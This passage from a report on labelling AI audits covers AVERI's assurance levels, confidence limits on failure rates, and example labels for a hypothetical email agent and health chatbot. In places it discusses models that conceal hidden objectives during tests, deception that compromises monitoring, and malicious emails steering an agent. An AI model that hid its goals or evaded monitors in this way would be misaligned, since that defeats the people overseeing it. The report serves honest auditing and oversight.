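A label that gives an upper limit on the failure rate would be clearer than one that says "nothing has come to our attention." If an auditor runs *n* independent tests that are typical of real use and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The phrase would be true after 30 clean tests, when the rate could still be as high as 10%, and after 3,000, when it could be as high as 0.1%.

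### AVERI's four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable AI. Each level describes how deeply the auditors looked and what they could still have missed. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

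| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in parts the auditors didn't sample; hidden systems | $1 million or more |
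| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

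In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They expected the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment. Real audits may not match a single level. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR had the interviews and internal records that AAL-2 involves, but it did not get to try the company's unreleased models.

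The columns on what an audit can and can't detect are the most useful part of the scheme, because they show readers which conclusions to avoid. The names of the levels are more likely to mislead. A level measures the auditors' confidence, not the system's safety. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, and "AAL-3, high assurance" on its website would still look like a good grade. Any label that gives the level should therefore also give the auditors' conclusion.

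Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They still call it an audit, so a company could advertise itself as "audited" after three weeks of tests.

Brown, whose company sells audits under ISAE 3000, thinks new scales are unnecessary. Brown's article doesn't mention AVERI, but it lists "opinion tiering" among the problems that existing assurance standards already address. A second meaning for "limited assurance" could confuse people, but AVERI's levels show whether the auditors could have caught a company that was deliberately hiding something, which "limited" and "reasonable" don't.

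Another criticism is that the lower levels can't support some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the tests leaves the same record as a model that has none. The tests can show that a model has a certain ability, and they are often good enough to set an upper limit on its bias. A company with an AAL-1 audit could therefore fairly advertise a limit on its model's bias, but it couldn't fairly claim that the model "is not deceptive". Looking inside the model may help, though Seth and Sankarapu don't think the methods are mature enough yet to rule out a hidden objective on their own.

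The levels also rise mainly with access and time, which don't matter equally for every question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying the auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the program that analysed the answers. More queries and a bigger program helped more than access when the auditor was estimating how differently a model treated two groups. But access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported false answers. The simulations used small, simple models, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a large chatbot. Still, the results suggest that readers can't rely on a single level to judge how far to trust an audit on every property.

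According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), existing schemes, including AVERI's, also leave out whether a company's staff understand the systems they are building. That omission matters more as AI does more of the research.

### What a label should state

Whichever scale the auditors use, a careful reader needs ten pieces of information. They won't all fit on a badge, so the company has to decide what goes in the line everyone sees and what goes in a linked statement. The line should include anything whose omission would mislead an ordinary reader. The note about new drugs had only 37 words, so about 40 words is a sensible limit for the line.

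| Information | In the visible line | In the linked statement |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | The part checked and its version | Exact code or model, settings and connected tools |
| Property | What the part does or doesn't do, in plain words | The formal specification or the test criteria |
| Method | One verb, such as "proved" or "tested" | Tools, number of tests and hours of work |
| Exclusions | The most important one | All of them, with reasons |
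| Assumptions | Any that the user has to make true | All of them |
| Checker and payer | Who did the check | Who chose and paid the checker, and other ties |
| Access | Nothing, unless the limits were severe | What the checker saw, and what the company refused or redacted |
| Date and expiry | Month of the check, and whether it has expired | The changes that would end its validity |
| Unresolved findings | Any serious ones | Every finding, with the company's plans |
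| Evidence | A link to the statement | The full report, or the proof and instructions for rechecking it |

A label should name the specific part that somebody checked. "Formally verified AI agent" applies the proof to the whole agent, while "we proved that the permission checker..." limits it to one program. The label should also state the property precisely enough to check. Brown points out that nobody can audit the claim "The system is fair", but an auditor can check whether selection rates stay within a stated tolerance.

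A record can be accurate and still cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the example of a tool that stopped reading web pages after 8,388,608 bytes. Its record of a longer page was correct and had not been tampered with, but it described only the beginning of the page. The paper recommends that each important record state what it was drawn from, whether the check finished and what the checkers excluded.

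A label that uses the word "independent" also needs to explain it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors that the companies select. Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade independence as the lowest of three scores, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence.

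Shared technology matters when one AI system checks another. Suppose each misses a fraction *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Both then miss

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

of the faults. If each misses 20% and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%. If they always miss the same faults, they miss 20%, and the second system adds nothing. If an AI did the checking, the linked statement should therefore name the model it used.

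The linked statement should also mention any control the company had over publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

A label on an AI system needs more than an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A label could say that it expires after six months or when the company replaces the model, whichever comes first.

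### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a company sells Clerk, an AI agent that handles a user's email and files. A language model decides what to do. Before each action, a small program called the permission checker compares it with a list of actions the user has allowed, such as "send email to colleagues". The company's engineers proved this program correct, and the company now advertises Clerk as a "formally verified AI agent". It could write instead:

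> In October 2026, our engineers proved that Clerk 3.2's permission checker approves only actions on your allowed list. The proof does not cover the AI, which can still choose harmful actions from that list.

Another company sells Juno, a chatbot that answers health questions. In March 2026 an outside firm called Larkfield spent two weeks testing Juno 4. The company released Juno 5 in June and still advertises Juno as "independently audited for safety". An accurate version would be:

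> Larkfield tested Juno 4 for two weeks in March 2026 and found dangerous advice in 6 of 300 chats about drug doses. You are using Juno 5, which no outsider has tested.

The linked statements would fill in the rest:

| Information | Clerk | Juno |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | The permission checker in Clerk 3.2 (1,400 lines of code) | Juno 4, with the settings that customers had in March 2026 |
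| Property | The checker approves an action only if it is on the user's list | Juno doesn't recommend dangerous doses or encourage self-harm |
| Method | A Lean proof that covers every possible request | 600 chats, half about doses and half about self-harm; a nurse graded the answers |
| Exclusions | The language model, its tools, and the code that passes its requests to the checker | Other health topics, long conversations, languages other than English |
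| Assumptions | Every action goes through the checker, which nobody has tested for third-party plug-ins; Lean, the compiler and the hardware work | The test chats resemble customers' chats |
| Checker and payer | The company's own engineers; no outside review | Larkfield; Juno's maker chose the firm, paid it and picked the topics |
| Access | All the source code | The ordinary chat window |
| Date and expiry | October 2026; expires when the checker's code changes | March 2026; expired in June with the release of Juno 5 |
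| Unresolved findings | None known | Six dangerous answers about doses; the maker says Juno 5 fixes them, but no outsider has checked |
| Evidence | The proof files and the command that rechecks them | Larkfield's full report |

A reader of the Clerk statement can conclude that the checker won't approve a payment the user hasn't allowed, even if a malicious email causes the language model to request one. The original label didn't mention this valuable guarantee. But the statement doesn't imply that Clerk behaves sensibly. If the user has allowed it to delete files, Clerk could delete the wrong ones and the theorem would still be true.

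Readers can use the Juno statement to estimate roughly how often the old version gave dangerous answers. Six dangerous answers in 300 chats is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. Larkfield found no dangerous answers in the 300 chats about self-harm, so by the 3/*n* rule the true rate was probably below 1%. If customers had 50,000 such chats a month, there could still be up to 500 dangerous answers a month.

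None of these figures apply to Juno 5, which may be better or worse. The company once paid for outside tests and published a bad result, which is mildly reassuring about the company but gives the reader almost no information about the current product. The company could ask Larkfield to repeat the 600 chats with Juno 5, which should cost less than the original work because the tests already exist.

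### An order of questions for readers

It makes sense to start with the questions that can end the inquiry early. Those about scope come before those about the quality of the work, because a rigorous check of the wrong thing doesn't help. In the risk calculation near the start of this report, most of the remaining risk lay outside the audit's scope.

Consider a user who worries that a malicious email could trick Clerk into sending confidential files to a stranger:

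1. Is this the version I would use? Yes, it is Clerk 3.2. (A reader of the Juno label could stop here.)
2. Does the property rule out the harm I'm worried about? It does if the user has allowed email only to colleagues, but not if the list allows email to anyone.
3. What has to be true that nobody has checked? Every action has to go through the checker, and a user with third-party plug-ins can't count on that.
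4. How strong is the method? It is very strong for the checker itself, because the proof covers every request.
5. Who did the work, and what could they see? The company's own engineers did it, with full access to the code. Their interest in the result matters less than it would for private tests, because anyone can recheck the proof. But somebody outside the company should read the specification.
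6. What has changed since, and what is still unresolved? The company reports nothing.

The user can now limit email to colleagues and avoid plug-ins, which removes the two main gaps. A user who needs to email strangers should be as careful with confidential files as with an agent that has no label.

### Would anyone read it?

The visible line would be short, like the drug notes that changed people's choices. People skip long disclaimers, including ten-row statements, but the full statement is mainly for those who check products on behalf of others, such as corporate buyers, insurers and journalists. Most of the public learned about the redactions in METR's assessment from such readers, if at all.

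A coloured grade would be even shorter, but the experiments on AI labels suggest that people would follow it whether or not it was accurate.

A short line can also mislead if the company chooses the least embarrassing exclusion to mention. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary of the audit and that the auditor attest that the summary is fair. The auditor could do the same for the short line. Even then, some people would read the line and ignore it, as many did with the note about new drugs.

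### Would bold labels win?

Competition is a harder problem. At the end of the "breakthrough" trial, more than 90% of people choosing between two drugs for a life-threatening condition picked the one whose description included that word. Clerk, with its candid label, may likewise lose customers to a rival agent labeled "formally verified". Brundage and colleagues worry about adverse selection of this kind among AI developers.

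The trial doesn't show how large the loss would be, because people weren't choosing between a bold label and a candid one. Choosing the "breakthrough" drug may also have been sensible, since the designation is somewhat informative. The token prices of audited crypto projects didn't detectably depend on how many problems the auditors listed. This is slightly encouraging, because it suggests that companies may lose less than they fear by being candid about findings.

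A company can't remove the disadvantage by itself, but a regulator or a large group of buyers could require the same format from every seller and restrict certain words. In an editorial published with the trial, Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg urged Congress and the FDA to abandon terms like "breakthrough", according to Reuters (2015). A similar rule for AI could allow "formally verified" only next to the name of the verified part.

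Making auditors legally liable for false assurance would also discourage bold claims, but it might narrow audits. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, cites a commenter who thought auditors facing liability should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no answers are easier to put on a label honestly, but an auditor who gave only those would have to leave out judgements such as whether a company's staff feel able to report problems.
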